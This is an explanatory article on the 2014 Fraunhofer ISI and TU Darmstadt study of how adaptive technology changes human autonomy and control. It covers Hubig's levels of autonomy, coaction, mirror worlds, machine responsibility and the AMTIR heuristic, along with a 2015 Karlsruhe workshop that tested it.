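# Bruno Gransche and the 2014 German study on autonomy and control in human-technology interaction

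## What was the study, and what did it set out to answer?

*Wandel von Autonomie und Kontrolle durch neue Mensch-Technik-Interaktionen* (2014), by Bruno Gransche, Erduana Shala and colleagues, is the final report of a German research project on how people's autonomy and control change when the technology around them adapts to them and acts partly on its own. The title translates roughly as "How new human-technology interactions change autonomy and control". Germany's Federal Ministry of Education and Research (BMBF) funded the project, and the Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research (Fraunhofer ISI), an applied research institute in Karlsruhe, published the report. The project was closer to philosophy than to engineering, and it mainly produced a set of clarified concepts and the AMTIR heuristic, a list of questions for examining technical systems.

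### The commission and the authors

The ministry commissioned the study from Fraunhofer ISI in 2013, as Shala recalls in the foreword to *Die Autonomie des Menschen und der Maschine* (2014). The money came from a funding line for "scientific preliminary projects" within the ministry's programme on human-technology interaction for demographic change. The ministry wrote in its brochure *Ausgewählte Projekte der Mensch-Technik-Interaktion im demografischen Wandel* (2013) that this line was meant to support research on basic questions, such as new methods or empirical groundwork, and to build a community of specialists from several disciplines. The projects were small. Three of them, at universities in Bremen, Berlin and Bielefeld, had budgets between 170,000 and 247,000 euros, while a project in the same brochure to develop a drinking cup with sensors for older people had 1.6 million.

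Most of the brochure is about things like that cup, such as a supportive vest for older workers or tablet packaging with tiny radio sensors. The ministry looked beyond the hardware partly because it expected products to do better on the market if developers paid consistent attention to ethical, legal and social aspects. It also thought that supportive systems were becoming active companions, which was changing the relationship between people and technology.

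Another reason is probably that the word "autonomy" had come to mean two things. Assistance systems were meant to help older people stay independent, and engineers had begun to call the systems autonomous too. Shala quotes a robotics handbook in which Matthias Haun predicted, almost in passing, that "autonomous robots" would take over a large part of care for the elderly. Nobody can clearly ask whether a more autonomous robot leaves its owner more or less autonomous while the word has both meanings.

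According to TU Darmstadt's poster *Projektlinie „Neue Mensch-Technik-Relationen“*, the project team wanted an understanding of autonomy and control that would also cover future forms of interaction. They meant to organize a scattered field of theory so that gaps in the research would show, and to supply definitions that both basic and applied researchers could use.

The report has six authors. Gransche, Shala and Simone Kimpeler worked at Fraunhofer ISI. Christoph Hubig, Suzana Alpsancar and Sebastian Harrach came from the Technical University of Darmstadt, where Hubig held a chair in philosophy and Harrach belonged to a computing laboratory. Gransche, the first-named author, is a philosopher of technology. He later applied the project's results with Lorenz Erdmann, a Fraunhofer colleague. The resulting working paper, *Gestaltungsoptionen technischer Assistenzsysteme unter dem Blickwinkel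 der Nachhaltigkeit* (2015), summarizes the study's theory.

Some of that theory appeared earlier in Shala's own work. She submitted her master's thesis, *Die Autonomie des Menschen und der Maschine*, to the philosophy institute of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in 2012 and put a lightly revised version online two years later. She ended it by demanding that people keep clear what "autonomy" covers as technology advances. They are responsible for this, she argued, because they invented both their own autonomy and that of the machine. In the foreword, she presents the ministry's commission as taking up the same demand barely a year afterwards. The literature behind the study includes several writers she had discussed, among them the philosopher Mathias Gutmann, one of her supervisors.

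### The central question

According to Gransche and Erdmann, the project's guiding question was how people can use autonomy as a guide for researching, designing and living with present and future technology, so that assistance and autonomy, and comfort and control, stay in an acceptable and desirable balance.

The question concerns how people should hand tasks to technology, and leaves little room for whether they should. The authors assumed that people will keep doing so and that they gain something by it. They also held that people should both accept the balance between autonomy and control and have reason to want it, since people may accept an arrangement only because they see no alternative.

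Gransche and Erdmann write that the conceptual work and the heuristic made the question answerable, which is a more modest claim than having answered it. The right balance for a care robot need not be right for a search engine, and the study offers a vocabulary and a procedure for working through each case rather than a general formula.

### What autonomy and control mean

"Autonomy" joins the Greek words for self and law. Shala traces its political use to the fifth century BC, when Greek city states used the word to demand independence from other powers. Immanuel Kant gave the idea its moral form in the eighteenth century, when he described a person as autonomous if she acts on a law she gives herself. Shala found no definition that fits every modern use of the word, but all the philosophical uses she compared shared the outline of Kant's self-legislating person.

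In the thesis, Shala follows the philosopher Annemarie Pieper in separating personal autonomy, which every human being has and cannot lose, from the capacity to act autonomously, which requires intentions and the ability to fit means to ends. This distinction bears directly on assistance for old people. A man with advanced dementia has lost much of the capacity to act autonomously but still has personal autonomy, which other people have to secure for him.

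Control is a more practical notion than autonomy. A person controls a process if she can steer it, see how it is going and step in when it goes wrong. She can have a good deal of autonomy with little control, as when she decides for her own reasons to let somebody else take over. For Gransche and Erdmann, all action with technical assistance lies on a continuum between the control a person hands to the technology and the control she keeps over her own action. On this view every assisted action involves some delegation, so it is useful to find out what she has delegated and how much.

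Engineers meant something narrower by "autonomous". At a conference on intelligent autonomous systems in Amsterdam in 1986, participants described autonomy as the result of splitting a task between sensors, a control module and a model of the world. The roboticist George Bekey later defined it as the ability to operate in a real environment for extended periods without external control. In a German textbook, a software agent is autonomous if it works independently on a task somebody has given it. Such an agent decides how to do the task, but not whether the task is worth doing. Shala, who collected these definitions, wonders why the textbook does not simply use the word "independent".

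A stricter engineering sense of autonomy comes closer to the Greek. Shala takes it from Tim Smithers, who distinguished automatic systems, which regulate themselves by rules their makers built in, from autonomous systems, which develop their own rules for regulating their behaviour. Gutmann and his co-authors arranged the same development in stages, from the hammer through cars with driver warnings and the automatic lift to systems that determine, in a given context, which functions to carry out and how. In the later stages the user has less and less say over both ends and means. Shala insists that even so, the system pursues the purpose its makers built it for, however freely it chooses its methods.

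Shala reports a ranking by the roboticist Sebastian Thrun in which industrial robots need the least autonomy and personal service robots the most. A robot that works close to people needs more safeguards, and it can predict people less well than they can predict it. Engineers therefore had reason to build the most autonomy into machines for places such as the homes of older people, which the ministry's programme addressed.

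They seldom asked how this affected the people living there. Gransche and Erdmann call developers' understanding of autonomy and control inconsistent and largely limited to the system, and name David Feil-Seifer and Maja Matarić as a rare exception. In an article on socially assistive robots, Feil-Seifer and Matarić reserved "autonomy" for the patient or user and wrote "robot autonomy" for the machine. Shala had singled out the same article. Her survey of how engineers use the term relies mostly on textbooks and seven issues of one robotics magazine from 2009 to 2011. That is little evidence for judging a whole profession, though the definitions she quotes do support her conclusion.

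### Technology as a medium

The authors also treat technology as a medium, an idea Hubig had worked out in *Die Kunst des Möglichen*, a philosophy of technology whose first volume appeared in 2006. The authors thought that most people start from the wrong picture, in which technology consists of devices, meaning objects with functions that a person picks up, uses and puts away. Gransche and Erdmann consider this picture outdated and too narrow to capture how technology and social life shape each other.

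A medium in this sense is a structure that makes actions possible and, in doing so, limits them. Hubig calls an action "technical" only when people try to secure the link between a means and an end so that the same result follows each time. Securing a result opens a possibility, because people can now count on it, but also closes others, because anything that would disturb the result has to be removed.

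A drinking cup described in the ministry's brochure illustrates the difference. Thirst often fades with age, so the cup has sensors that identify the drinker and record how much he or she drinks, and the best amount is calculated. Anyone who thinks of the cup as a device will ask whether the sensors measure correctly and how long the battery lasts, which are good questions but don't address the owner's autonomy.

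As a medium, the cup looks different, because it changes both an old woman's options and what it means to take one of them. It lets her keep track of her drinking without a nurse to count the glasses, which may help her to go on living alone. But there is now a correct amount to drink. She can still drink little in the evening so that she sleeps through the night, but then she falls short of a target, and there is a record of it. Somebody decided who may read the record, and whether she can change the target, before she first used the cup. It would be hard to say that she simply has more freedom than before, or less.

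Gransche and Erdmann preferred this idea because, if technology opens and limits what people can do, autonomy and control are already part of the concept of technology and bound up with each other. The device picture would have to add them afterwards as side effects. They also quote Hubig's 2011 remark that absolute autonomy of either the system or the human would, strictly speaking, end the interaction. If the cup's owner ignored everything it reported, she would just have an ordinary cup, and if the system decided every sip, she would have nothing to do. Between these extremes, it matters which kinds of decision people delegate, and Hubig distinguishes three levels of autonomy for this purpose: choosing the means, deciding on the strategy and setting the purpose.

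Gransche and Erdmann see a difficulty with treating technology as whatever structures people's possibilities, because someone who asks whether they stand in a relation to technology could hardly ever answer no. Users of the heuristic must therefore first name the particular technology they want to examine.

### The earlier work behind the study

The authors could draw on much earlier work about who or what acts when people act with machines. The sociologist Werner Rammert had argued that action in such cases is distributed across people and technical systems, and that each can contribute more or less of it. He thought the old formula of a human steering a machine no longer described this. When the owner of the cup drinks another glass, the action is partly hers and partly that of the sensors and whoever set the target. Rammert's *Technik in Aktion* (2003) opens with a section on the relation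 of humans and technology "beyond autonomy and control". Gransche and Erdmann treat his view as basic to any adequate description of action in which people and technology are closely entwined. Hubig went further and described a tendency towards fusions, in which an observer can no longer tell the human share from the machine's.

In their 1998 paper on the extended mind, Andy Clark and David Chalmers made the related argument that things outside the head can be part of a person's cognitive processes. Their best-known example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who relies on a notebook as other people rely on memory. If they are right, a technical aid can be part of a person's capacity to govern herself, and taking it away to make her more independent would harm her. But anyone who redesigns such an aid would also be changing part of how she thinks.

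The authors took the "autonomy paradoxon" from Alexander Riegler, who used the term for the question of how people should deal with a system that optimises itself by processes they can no longer follow. Shala had already devoted a section of her thesis to this question. She defended the view that people can still govern such a system from outside, even if they can't understand its workings, by setting limits on its autonomy. That is plausible where someone can state the limits in advance and notice when the system crosses them. It helps less where the harm is a slow change in the user's own habits.

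In his work on free will, Daniel Dennett ties autonomy and control to people's ability to reflect on themselves and choose among alternatives, in contrast to Rammert and to Clark and Chalmers. Gransche and Erdmann read him as saying that the ends humans set remain essential even if technical progress has no limit. Gutmann also stressed the human freedom to set ends, whereas Erich Prem had proposed in the 1990s to use a single concept of autonomy for people and machines.

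These positions do not form a single theory, and the first two could easily undermine the last. If action and thought both extend into the surroundings, it becomes hard to say whose purposes they serve. Hubig responded by keeping Kant's standard for people while granting that machines do some of the acting. In his view, a system may choose the means, and even the strategy, but only someone who can accept or reject the purpose, and answer for it, acts in the full sense.

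## How do adaptive systems change autonomy, control and responsibility?

### Levels of autonomy and control

The study divides autonomy into three levels so that people can say which part of an action they have handed over and which they have kept. Hubig took up this part of the project in *Die Kunst des Möglichen III* (2015) and explained the levels with examples from driving. At the operational level, a person or system chooses the means, such as braking or swerving. At the strategic level, they choose the best way to achieve a purpose that is already fixed. An assistance system works at this level when it chooses between softening a collision, avoiding it and accepting a less harmful one. At the moral level, a person accepts or rejects the rules and highest goals behind the action.

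People can act autonomously under rules they did not invent. For example, a driver who slows down outside a school because she thinks the speed limit is right is acting autonomously. According to Hubig, she must recognise the rule as binding on her and understand herself as the one who recognises it. A technical system may contain a representation of its rules, and perhaps of itself, but in his view it cannot recognise them in this way. People can therefore delegate the operational and strategic levels but never the moral one.

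A driver using a navigation system can give up one level of autonomy and keep the others. Suppose a woman driving to Munich to see her sister chooses the destination and lets the system choose the route, but still steers and brakes. While she follows the directions, she gives up strategic autonomy and keeps the other two kinds. If she plans the route herself and switches on automated steering, she keeps strategic autonomy and gives up operational autonomy. She could also give up both and still decide whether the visit is worth making. In *Normgiving Technology?* (2024), Gransche makes the same distinction for an autopilot, which has operational autonomy if it follows a given route and strategic autonomy if it can select one.

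Hubig and Gransche draw the boundary of the middle level differently. In a chapter of *Autonome Systeme und Arbeit*, edited by Hirsch-Kreinsen and Karačić (2019), Hubig includes the choice of purposes in strategic autonomy, provided that somebody else has set the general goals. His example is a system that plans a whole factory's work, taking account of late deliveries and the workers' limits, and drops a purpose that looks unattainable. Gransche puts setting purposes at the moral level. The difference matters for large tasks, because a system with only a vague goal has to pick many purposes along the way. Both agree that only people can accept or reject the general goals.

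Each level of autonomy has a matching level of control. Operational control means correcting, strengthening, weakening or stopping the use of a means during the action. Strategic control means keeping the whole process on course. A farmer does this by fencing a pasture to prevent trouble or watering a field before it dries up, and a thermostat does it by comparing the actual temperature with the desired one and correcting the difference. Moral control means asking whether the delegation is right, and starting, allowing or ending it accordingly.

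Hubig thinks losing operational control can be a welcome relief as long as the person can still judge the arrangement and end it. He speaks of alienation when the strategies behind a system are opaque in principle, or when many people's use of it produces regulating effects that nobody intended. He also thinks people should not delegate in ways that leave them unable to do without the system's benefits. This condition is demanding, because a driver who has followed a device's directions for ten years may no longer be able to find her way without it, even though she can switch it off whenever she likes.

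### From tools to systems

What users can foresee and correct depends on their relation to the technology. Hubig describes these relations as ideal types, which real devices often mix.

Someone planing a board holds all three levels of autonomy. She feels immediately how the blade is cutting and can change the pressure or angle at any moment, so she can foresee and correct nearly everything within the limits of her strength and attention. Car designers have imitated this relation between user and tool, for example with the many round dials of sports cars in the 1960s and 1970s. The imitation can mislead, because a car with electronic stability control intervenes when the driver tries to skid deliberately, and the driver is then no longer using a tool.

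The user of a washing machine chooses a programme and waits. She can foresee the result if all goes well, but she learns only whether the machine has worked, and she can correct little beyond stopping it or starting again. She relies on the manufacturer for everything in between. Alpsancar, who also co-wrote the study, compares using navigation and parking assistants to this in her chapter for *Unterwachen und Schlafen*, edited by Andreas, Kasprowicz and Rieger (2018). The user gains convenience but loses some experience. Cruise control, soft suspension and good sound insulation hide the state of the road from the driver. Hubig recalls an Airbus landing in Warsaw in which the crew could not activate reverse thrust on a slippery runway, because the sensors detected too little friction and registered the wheels as standing still.

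A partly autonomous system also checks the conditions under which it can work, which a machine's operator previously had to do herself. A networked car registers its surroundings and the driver's habits and uses them to interpret the situation. The driver can foresee that the car will pursue the goal, but not how. She can correct only what the interface shows her and lets her change. Hubig observes that users begin to see themselves as variables of the system, adapting to its requirements to get its benefits.

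Designers then must decide what should happen in an emergency. They can give the driver full control, as though the car were a tool again, or lock her out because people under stress make mistakes. Alpsancar cites Google's prototype self-driving car, whose interface did not let the occupant choose whether to ride as pilot, supervisor or passenger.

### Coaction

Engineers call any contact between a person and a computer "interaction". Hubig, following the sociologists Max Weber and Niklas Luhmann, reserves the word for action that refers to another's action and depends on what each side thinks the other expects. When two people carry a wardrobe downstairs, for example, the man in front slows down before the landing because he assumes his partner expects it. Such assumptions are often mistaken, and people correct them by talking while they work. Over time they settle into roles and conventions,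 which last until something goes wrong.

This can work with a technical system as long as its designers have built their own expectations into it. They assume that a typical user wants certain things, and the user can work out what they assumed. The expectations still belong to people, who can in principle compare them and change the design.

An adaptive system forms its own profile of the user. It collects data through its sensors, finds patterns in them and changes how it will respond under certain conditions. Hubig calls the resulting dispositions quasi-expectations. The developers did not write them and often do not know them. The user cannot find out what these quasi-expectations are, so she cannot compare them with her own assumptions, and the system may be unable to detect that she has misunderstood it. Each side only reacts to the situation that their last moves produced together.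 This is coaction, and it differs from the earlier relations because the user can no longer find and correct a misunderstanding, even if the system works perfectly. Alpsancar adds that when a system acts before any request, the user may not even know that she is in a human-technology relation.

Sometimes the break occurs because the system registers more than the user does, or different things, and acts in a context she does not know. In other cases, users misunderstand how tasks are divided between them and the system. Hubig cites an experiment by the sociologists Johannes Weyer and Robin Fink in which many participants assumed that a system that had taken over some of the actions had also taken over the goals, so they stopped pursuing goals that were still their own responsibility. Hubig concludes that such people still have their moral autonomy but misjudge whether they are exercising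 it. This misjudgement is harder to notice than a restriction because nothing obstructs the user.

Heavy or widespread use can also change a system's behaviour in ways that neither users nor developers foresaw. Hubig thinks people cannot control these changes, whereas in the other cases they can at least judge the results afterwards. He still does not consider this a decisive objection, because people who apply learning algorithms to large datasets often hope for such surprises.

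People can also exploit a system's dispositions. In his chapter for Hirsch-Kreinsen and Karačić, Hubig imagines autonomous cars that minimise injuries by steering towards the best-protected vehicle when they cannot avoid a collision. Buyers would then have a reason to choose poorly protected cars, and the driver of a car full of people could take risks, expecting other cars to steer away from it.

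Hubig thinks coaction can turn back into interaction if users have a separate channel for clarifying their goals and what they have delegated. Alpsancar describes two such channels, one where users and developers would discuss the system's limits and another where the system would report on request how it reached its present state. In 2019 Hubig saw no prospect of such higher-level communication with intelligent systems. People can now ask an AI assistant in ordinary language why it did something, and tell it that it has misunderstood them, so the break is probably less complete than he described. But the assistant's explanation helps only if it matches what drives the system's behaviour, which users can rarely check.

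### Mirror worlds

In coaction, the two sides' expectations can diverge unnoticed. A mirror world has the opposite problem, because the system fits the user so well that she never has to correct anything. In the extreme case, she interacts only with herself. Hubig's main example is the filter bubble, in which search engines and social networks rank highest whatever matches a person's existing tastes and opinions. He says the companies do this to keep people online as long as possible. He finds the same pattern in homes that respond to facial expressions and in games whose characters suit the player's profile and offer no resistance.

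Hubig expects people in such surroundings to lose the ability to deal with what is strange or new. TU Darmstadt's poster adds that learning and training become harder. People learn largely when something turns out differently from what they expected. For example, a man whose news service leaves out every opinion he dislikes gets no practice in answering them. However, Hubig limits his claim to naive use of the internet and supports it with examples rather than measurements. Empirical research is needed to determine how close any real service comes to a mirror world.

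Hubig had earlier remarked that absolute autonomy of either the system or the human would end the interaction. Given his definition of interaction, this is close to a truism, because the two sides would have no expectations to coordinate. But it holds only if autonomy means independence, since two people with full moral autonomy interact all the time. The remark is also not much use as a warning, because interaction can break down long before either side is absolutely autonomous. Coaction needs only delegated autonomy, and in a mirror world interaction ends because the system gives way to the user on every point.

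### Can a machine be responsible?

Delegation makes it hard to say who caused what. Suppose an automated car swerves to avoid a cyclist and hits a parked van. The owner chose the journey, the system selected the manoeuvre, and engineers set the conditions for its training. Hubig points out that the distinction between a sufficient cause and a precondition can break down in such cases, because the precondition may be the only thing that allowed the cause to take effect. Nobody can isolate the engineers' contribution by rerunning the accident without it, as researchers can do with a single factor in a laboratory trial.

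Hubig asked in 2019 whether autonomous machines have responsibility, because people were already talking as if they did. People said, for example, that autonomous systems were responsible for factories without workers. He thinks such talk hides the people whose interests and decisions led to those factories.

For Hubig, an agent is responsible in the strong sense only if it acts on rules it has set or accepted, relates consciously to the world, causes the action, can adjust or abandon it as it unfolds, and can justify it by appeal to norms. He denies that machines, or people and machines acting as one, meet this standard. They can at most carry a weak responsibility within limits people have set, and whoever delegates to them remains responsible for doing so. People can also treat a machine as if it were responsible, for example to simplify compensation, but then they are only simulating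 an ascription of responsibility.

Hubig has no objection to ascribing elementary consciousness to intelligent systems, meaning that they represent things as having certain qualities or as worth seeking or avoiding. He also accepts that they can have a model of themselves. He thinks such a system could report that it lacked the information for a task, but could not say that it had the chance to learn the task and chose not to because it rejected the principles behind it.

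Hubig argues for this limit by showing that a self-model can never be complete, since the act of representing oneself would have to be both inside the model and outside it. But that applies to people too, so it cannot be what separates them from machines. The separation depends on his further claim, which he mostly asserts rather than proves, that people decide to recognise themselves as responsible and that nobody can build this act into a machine.

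### The dispute with Latour and Rammert

Some sociologists would reject the question because asking it already separates people from machines. Rammert treats action as distributed across both. The French sociologist Bruno Latour proposed that researchers describe people and things in the same terms and find out case by case which of them change what the others do. In his actor-network theory, a traffic-calming measure or a computer chip can count as an agent.

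Hubig accepts much of this and adopts Latour's idea that intentions, technology and nature exist only as fragments that shape one another. People form their intentions in surroundings that technology has already shaped, and a device is dead material until somebody uses it. It would therefore be too simple to attribute an accident to "the human" or "the technology". Hubig wants people to trace whole networks of responsibility, including who delegated what and how the system was trained.

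Hubig disagrees with Rammert mostly about description. Rammert and Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer had suggested calling what happens between people and machines "interactivity", whereas Hubig prefers to say that the machine's operation has the outward form of action. He also denies that his levels are degrees of self-activity, which is how Rammert's scheme would treat them. On his account, a machine could become far more independent without coming any closer to moral autonomy.

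In her chapter for Andreas and colleagues, Alpsancar traces Hubig's deeper disagreement with Latour to their attitudes to justification. Latour tells researchers to describe how things come about and to leave out questions of why. Hubig replies that even in a world full of mixtures of people and things, somebody has to judge which mixtures are better. He adds that Latour's own proposal for a better political order is a claim that only a subject can make and defend. Latour had dismissed dialectical philosophy for dividing the world into subjects and objects, but Alpsancar finds that this criticism largely does not apply to Hubig, who uses dialectic to examine concepts.

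Alpsancar recommends using both Latour's method and Hubig's approach. For autonomous driving, researchers could use Latour's method to trace how manufacturers, insurers, sensors and the roughly 3,000 people who die on German roads each year come to be included in or excluded from the definition of the technology. They could then use Hubig's approach to examine whether users can still accept or reject what the system does. Alpsancar also criticises Hubig for not examining how ethicists' own reports help to bring a technology about.

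None of this refutes Latour, and Alpsancar grants that Hubig's standard of reason guides only those who are willing to recognise it. But deciding who should answer for an accident requires some such standard, and a complete list of everything that contributed to the accident would not supply one.

### Autonomy as a metaphor

Ten years after the study, Gransche argued that technical "autonomy" is a metaphor. The word was applied first to states, then to persons and then to machines, and each time it kept part of its meaning and lost part. A robot is autonomous in that it runs without remote control, but it does not give itself laws, and the word makes this difference easy to overlook. Gransche quotes a paper from a US Air Force laboratory that attributes free will to autonomous systems because they can choose between options.

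In Gransche's view, machines select but do not decide, because somebody has already judged which options count and what would make one better than another. An autopilot that picks the best route applies criteria set by other people, and if it learns to change those criteria, it does so by rules that other people also set. Gransche calls this heteronomy, or subjection to another's law. He grants that upbringing and fear of punishment condition people too, but holds that people can always make an exception of themselves. No robot, he writes, could judge a rule to be valid for all robots, itself included, and then decide not to follow it just now.

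This difference is no longer clear from behaviour, since language models refuse requests and give reasons, and any of them could produce the robot's sentence if asked. Gransche could reply that such refusals follow criteria from training. But he concedes that people also find their norms in society, so his argument, like Hubig's, depends on whether someone can recognise a rule as their own. He considers it speculative to ask whether future machines might develop an equivalent of reason or will, and sets that question aside.

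His political argument holds up without an answer to that question. If a machine follows somebody's rules, the people it deals with are subject to those rules too, and they can ask who made them and by what right. Calling the machine autonomous makes people less likely to ask. Gransche also describes the metaphor as a strategy by which the real rule-makers deflect responsibility. His evidence for a strategy is thin, consisting mainly of definitions rather than cases in which a company escaped blame. He also fears that people who are used to autonomous machines will come to think of their own autonomy as rule-following and optimisation.

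Gransche clarifies the 2014 position more than he revises it. He keeps the three levels and quotes the 2014 definitions, in which he and his colleagues had already put "autonomous" in quotation marks when describing delegated decisions. He now says explicitly that only moral autonomy is autonomy in the literal sense. He explains that they used the word for the other two levels so that engineers could connect the model with their own terms, and that they accepted the risk of misunderstanding. By his later argument, that choice also helped spread the metaphor.

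## How can a particular system be examined for its effects on autonomy?

Finding out whose rules a system follows, and how much its users can still decide, requires examining that system in detail. Gransche and his co-authors on the 2014 study wrote the AMTIR heuristic for this purpose. The letters stand for autonomy, human, technology, interaction and relation. The heuristic has 16 dimensions, each with its own question, and Gransche and Erdmann reprint them all in their working paper.

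### The procedure

An examiner first names one technology and asks whether she is in a relation with it. She may be in one without knowing it, for example when a hidden camera films her. She then asks what kind of relation it is. This step is the longest and covers the relation type (from using a tool to coaction), four dimensions of effects and nine of design. Finally, she reviews her answers and asks whether they describe the system or only how it appears.

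For a user, the questions are roughly these:

| Part | Dimension | The user's question |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | Awareness | Am I in a relation with this technology, and do I know how far it extends? |
| Kind | Relation type | How much do I influence the system, and how much does it influence my action? |
| Effects | Expected performance | What can I expect the system to do? |
| Effects | Attribution | Which effects come from me and which from the technology? |
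| Effects | Consequences | Can I estimate the overall result? |
| Effects | Direction | Who or what contributes to the effects, and who or what feels them? |
| Design | Interface | Do I notice an interface? |
| Design | WEE boundary | Does control lie nearer to me or to the technology? |
| Design | Processes | What is happening on the technical side? |
| Design | Participation | Can I influence single steps, or only accept or reject a result? |
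| Design | Exit points | Can I pause or leave? |
| Design | Physical penetration | How far does the technology reach into my body? |
| Design | Embodiment | Is the technology virtual, or does it have a body? |
| Design | Mediation | Am I dealing mainly with technology, or with other people through it? |
| Design | Collective use | Do several people take part? |
| Check | Staging | Does the relation differ from what I take it to be? |

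The examiner can work out from the answers which levels of autonomy and control she has handed over. If she can only accept or reject a finished result, for example, she has given up the choice of means and cannot correct the process while it runs. The answers may change with time, place and social setting, so an examination on the first day of use is not enough. The heuristic's notes recommend empirical research on such changes.

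### Three versions of each question

Each question has versions for users, developers and governance, because what people can find out and change depends on their role. The difference is clear in the case of a torch app that secretly sends out its owner's location, an example from one of the heuristic's presentations.

The app looks like a torch and gives light, so the owner expects a torch. Under "expected performance", she asks what the app will do for her. The developer asks what she should and should not expect, and has to decide whether the app will mention the location data. At the governance level, those who take part in the relation or are affected by it ask how far anyone may leave her mistaken about what the app does.

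The user can judge the app only by how it looks and behaves. The developer knows about the location data but may have no reason to reveal it. If nobody else asked questions about the app, the owner's ignorance could be mistaken for a sign of successful design.

User and developer are roles, and one person can hold both. This happens in living labs, research settings where users and developers work on products together in real or realistic surroundings.

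### The WEE boundary, exit points and staging

The "WEE boundary" separates what the user can perceive, influence and decide from what the technology can. "WEE" abbreviates the German words for perception, influence and decision. Developers choose where to put this boundary, whether it can move with the situation, and how much control the user and the system each have over moving it.

When the Fraunhofer team presented the heuristic in 2015, one member said that the 2002 mid-air collision over Lake Constance had happened exactly at this boundary. A controller on the ground told one crew to descend while their cockpit warning system told them to climb, and they obeyed the controller. The other crew also descended, following their own warning system. The controller did not know what the warning systems had advised, and the rules did not make it clear enough whether the human's or the machine's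 instructions took priority.

An exit point lets the user step back from the relation, either for a while to think about its effects or for good. Developers can make leaving harder by rewarding people who stay or penalizing those who go. The driver who has come to depend on her navigation device can hardly leave it, even though she can switch it off.

Staging is the gap between what a system appears to be or do and what it actually is or does. In newer cars, the brake pedal looks and feels like a mechanical lever, but a complex system simulates the resistance under the driver's foot. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace, people carry out small tasks that can look to others like the work of software. It is named after a chess-playing "automaton" with a human player hidden inside. Whether the work appears to be done by a person or a machine matters because people tend to be more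 sympathetic and polite to other people than to machines.

Paro, a robot seal for dementia care, relies on staging. Its large round eyes and its reactions give patients the impression that it responds to them emotionally. According to Gransche and Erdmann, its main effect comes from this impression, whether or not it can feel anything.

One team member suggested that staging becomes a problem only when somebody deliberately deceives the user. This rule doesn't settle the case of Paro, whose designers intend the impression and whose users may be unable to see through it. The brake pedal could also mislead a driver even if nobody meant to deceive her. Asking about staging helps an examiner find the gap, but she needs other reasons to decide whether the gap is acceptable.

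### A shopping assistant

Suppose a man in a supermarket asks an app which coffee is the most sustainable. Gransche and Erdmann discuss such assistants under several dimensions, and their points can be combined into one examination.

The type of relation depends on how the app works. If it shows everybody the same ratings, the man is operating something like a machine. If it learns from his purchases and adjusts its advice, he is in coaction with it and may not know what it has inferred about him.

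Under "expected performance", he expects advice about the environment. But the company behind the app may have sold the top place to a coffee brand, and he couldn't tell this hidden advertising from advice, because he would see the same green symbol either way. Gransche and Erdmann therefore want the app to explain, at least once or on request, which data it uses and how it weighs factors such as resource use and emissions. This would help, but he can't check the data while standing in front of the shelf, so in practice he either trusts the developers or stops using the app.

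Even an honest developer would find it hard to estimate the consequences of buying one coffee rather than another. The app needs data on production, transport and recycling for every product on the shelf, in consistent quality and over a long period, and people have to agree on how to weigh the data. Often nobody yet knows which of two products is better. A single score would hide much of this, because a middling total can come from middling values throughout or from very good and very bad ones that cancel out. Too much information is no better, since the shopper may ignore it all. Designers at the 2015 workshop suggested traffic lights or colour scales as a compromise.

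Examining the direction of effects means considering people other than the man using the phone. Coffee growers and any advertisers gain or lose from the app's recommendation. The app could also exclude customers who find it too difficult to use, which the workshop participants wanted designers to avoid.

At the WEE boundary, the app has data about supply chains that he cannot see from the shop floor. He knows he has a two-year-old with him and is in a hurry, which the app may not detect. This is a reason to let him decide how much information appears and when, even if the app makes the comparison.

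As for exit points, one workshop participant wanted assistants to teach people sustainable habits until they could manage alone. A man who only follows the app's green symbol may never learn why one coffee is better than another, and after some years he might be no better at choosing without the app than when he started.

The last thing to examine is the system's staging, or how it presents itself to the user. If a robot that guides the shopper along the aisles has a face and a voice, he might expect it to understand him as a human shop assistant would. Gransche and Erdmann recommend little staging here, because users need to trust that the system does what it appears to do. They compare this trust with trust in product labels. German shoppers still largely trust the consumer-testing foundation Stiftung Warentest, but there are so many other labels, some of doubtful reliability, that people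 pay limited attention to them.

The examination gives the developer specific things to change, such as disclosing how the ratings are produced or letting the man set his own priorities, but it doesn't produce a verdict on the app. It also raises a dispute that no developer can settle alone, about whether an app may steer people towards the more sustainable product without full disclosure if a community has decided that they should buy it. The workshop participants were critical of this kind of steering, known as nudging.

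### The workshop in Karlsruhe

Gransche, Erdmann and their Fraunhofer colleague Miriam Klöpper tried out the heuristic with practitioners in Karlsruhe on 26 June 2015. The workshop dealt with assistance systems for the home, shopping and travel. It was part of INNOLAB, a project on living labs that the research ministry also funded. When a participant asked whether autonomy and control were the main subject, one of the organisers said no. The organisers wanted to know how designers could help people act more sustainably.

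The list of participants has thirteen names, including the three from Fraunhofer ISI. The others came from organisations such as Bosch, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, the 3D-printer company MakerBot and an association of German designers. The team had invited developers, designers, researchers and people who ran living labs. Nobody came specifically to represent ordinary users.

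In the morning, the organisers introduced the project, different ideas of sustainability and the heuristic, which the group discussed. In the afternoon, the participants wrote answers to four questions on coloured notes, presented them and debated them. They described the role sustainability played in their work and how they decided which of its effects users could notice. They also considered what would matter in designing a sustainable assistance system and how people could act more sustainably with one. None of the four questions required them to examine a real system on all 16 dimensions. The day could therefore show whether the heuristic gave designers useful ideas, but not whether two people applying it to the same system would reach the same answers.

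Three existing dimensions were found to be most important: expected performance, the ability to estimate consequences, and the ability to see through staging. A new dimension covered the "narrative" of the relation, meaning its cultural and aesthetic side. For example, a designer might present the most sustainable choice as the easiest and most intuitive one. This is close to the nudging that participants had criticised, so the new dimension would itself need to be examined for staging.

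The Fraunhofer team agreed on this selection without a vote by the participants, and partners in the INNOLAB project then added to it and checked it. Gransche and Erdmann acknowledge that users might have chosen differently, and mention exit points as a possible priority.

Much of the feedback was positive. A participant who already knew many checklists thought this one very good by comparison, and another intended to use it from then on. But one participant doubted that users, especially older people, could answer the questions. Another called the heuristic a great aid but far too difficult for users. A third thought it an excellent starting point that would not become a real instrument unless somebody adapted and reworded it.

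Participants also found that the questions took too little account of the situation, such as shopping with a small child, and did not distinguish a new product from an extension of an old one. One participant said that designers were lazy and hostile to methods, so somebody would have to persuade them to use this one, but another disagreed.

An organiser answered that the heuristic was a tool for designers and for governance, not a questionnaire to fill in. That is a reasonable defence of the developers' version, but it leaves unclear who would read the users' version. The answer is also awkward for a study that began in a programme for older people. The organisers admitted that they did not yet know how the heuristic would work in practice, and one remarked that as philosophers they had reached their limit. Gransche and Erdmann later proposed that design researchers and developers help reword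 the questions for particular cases.

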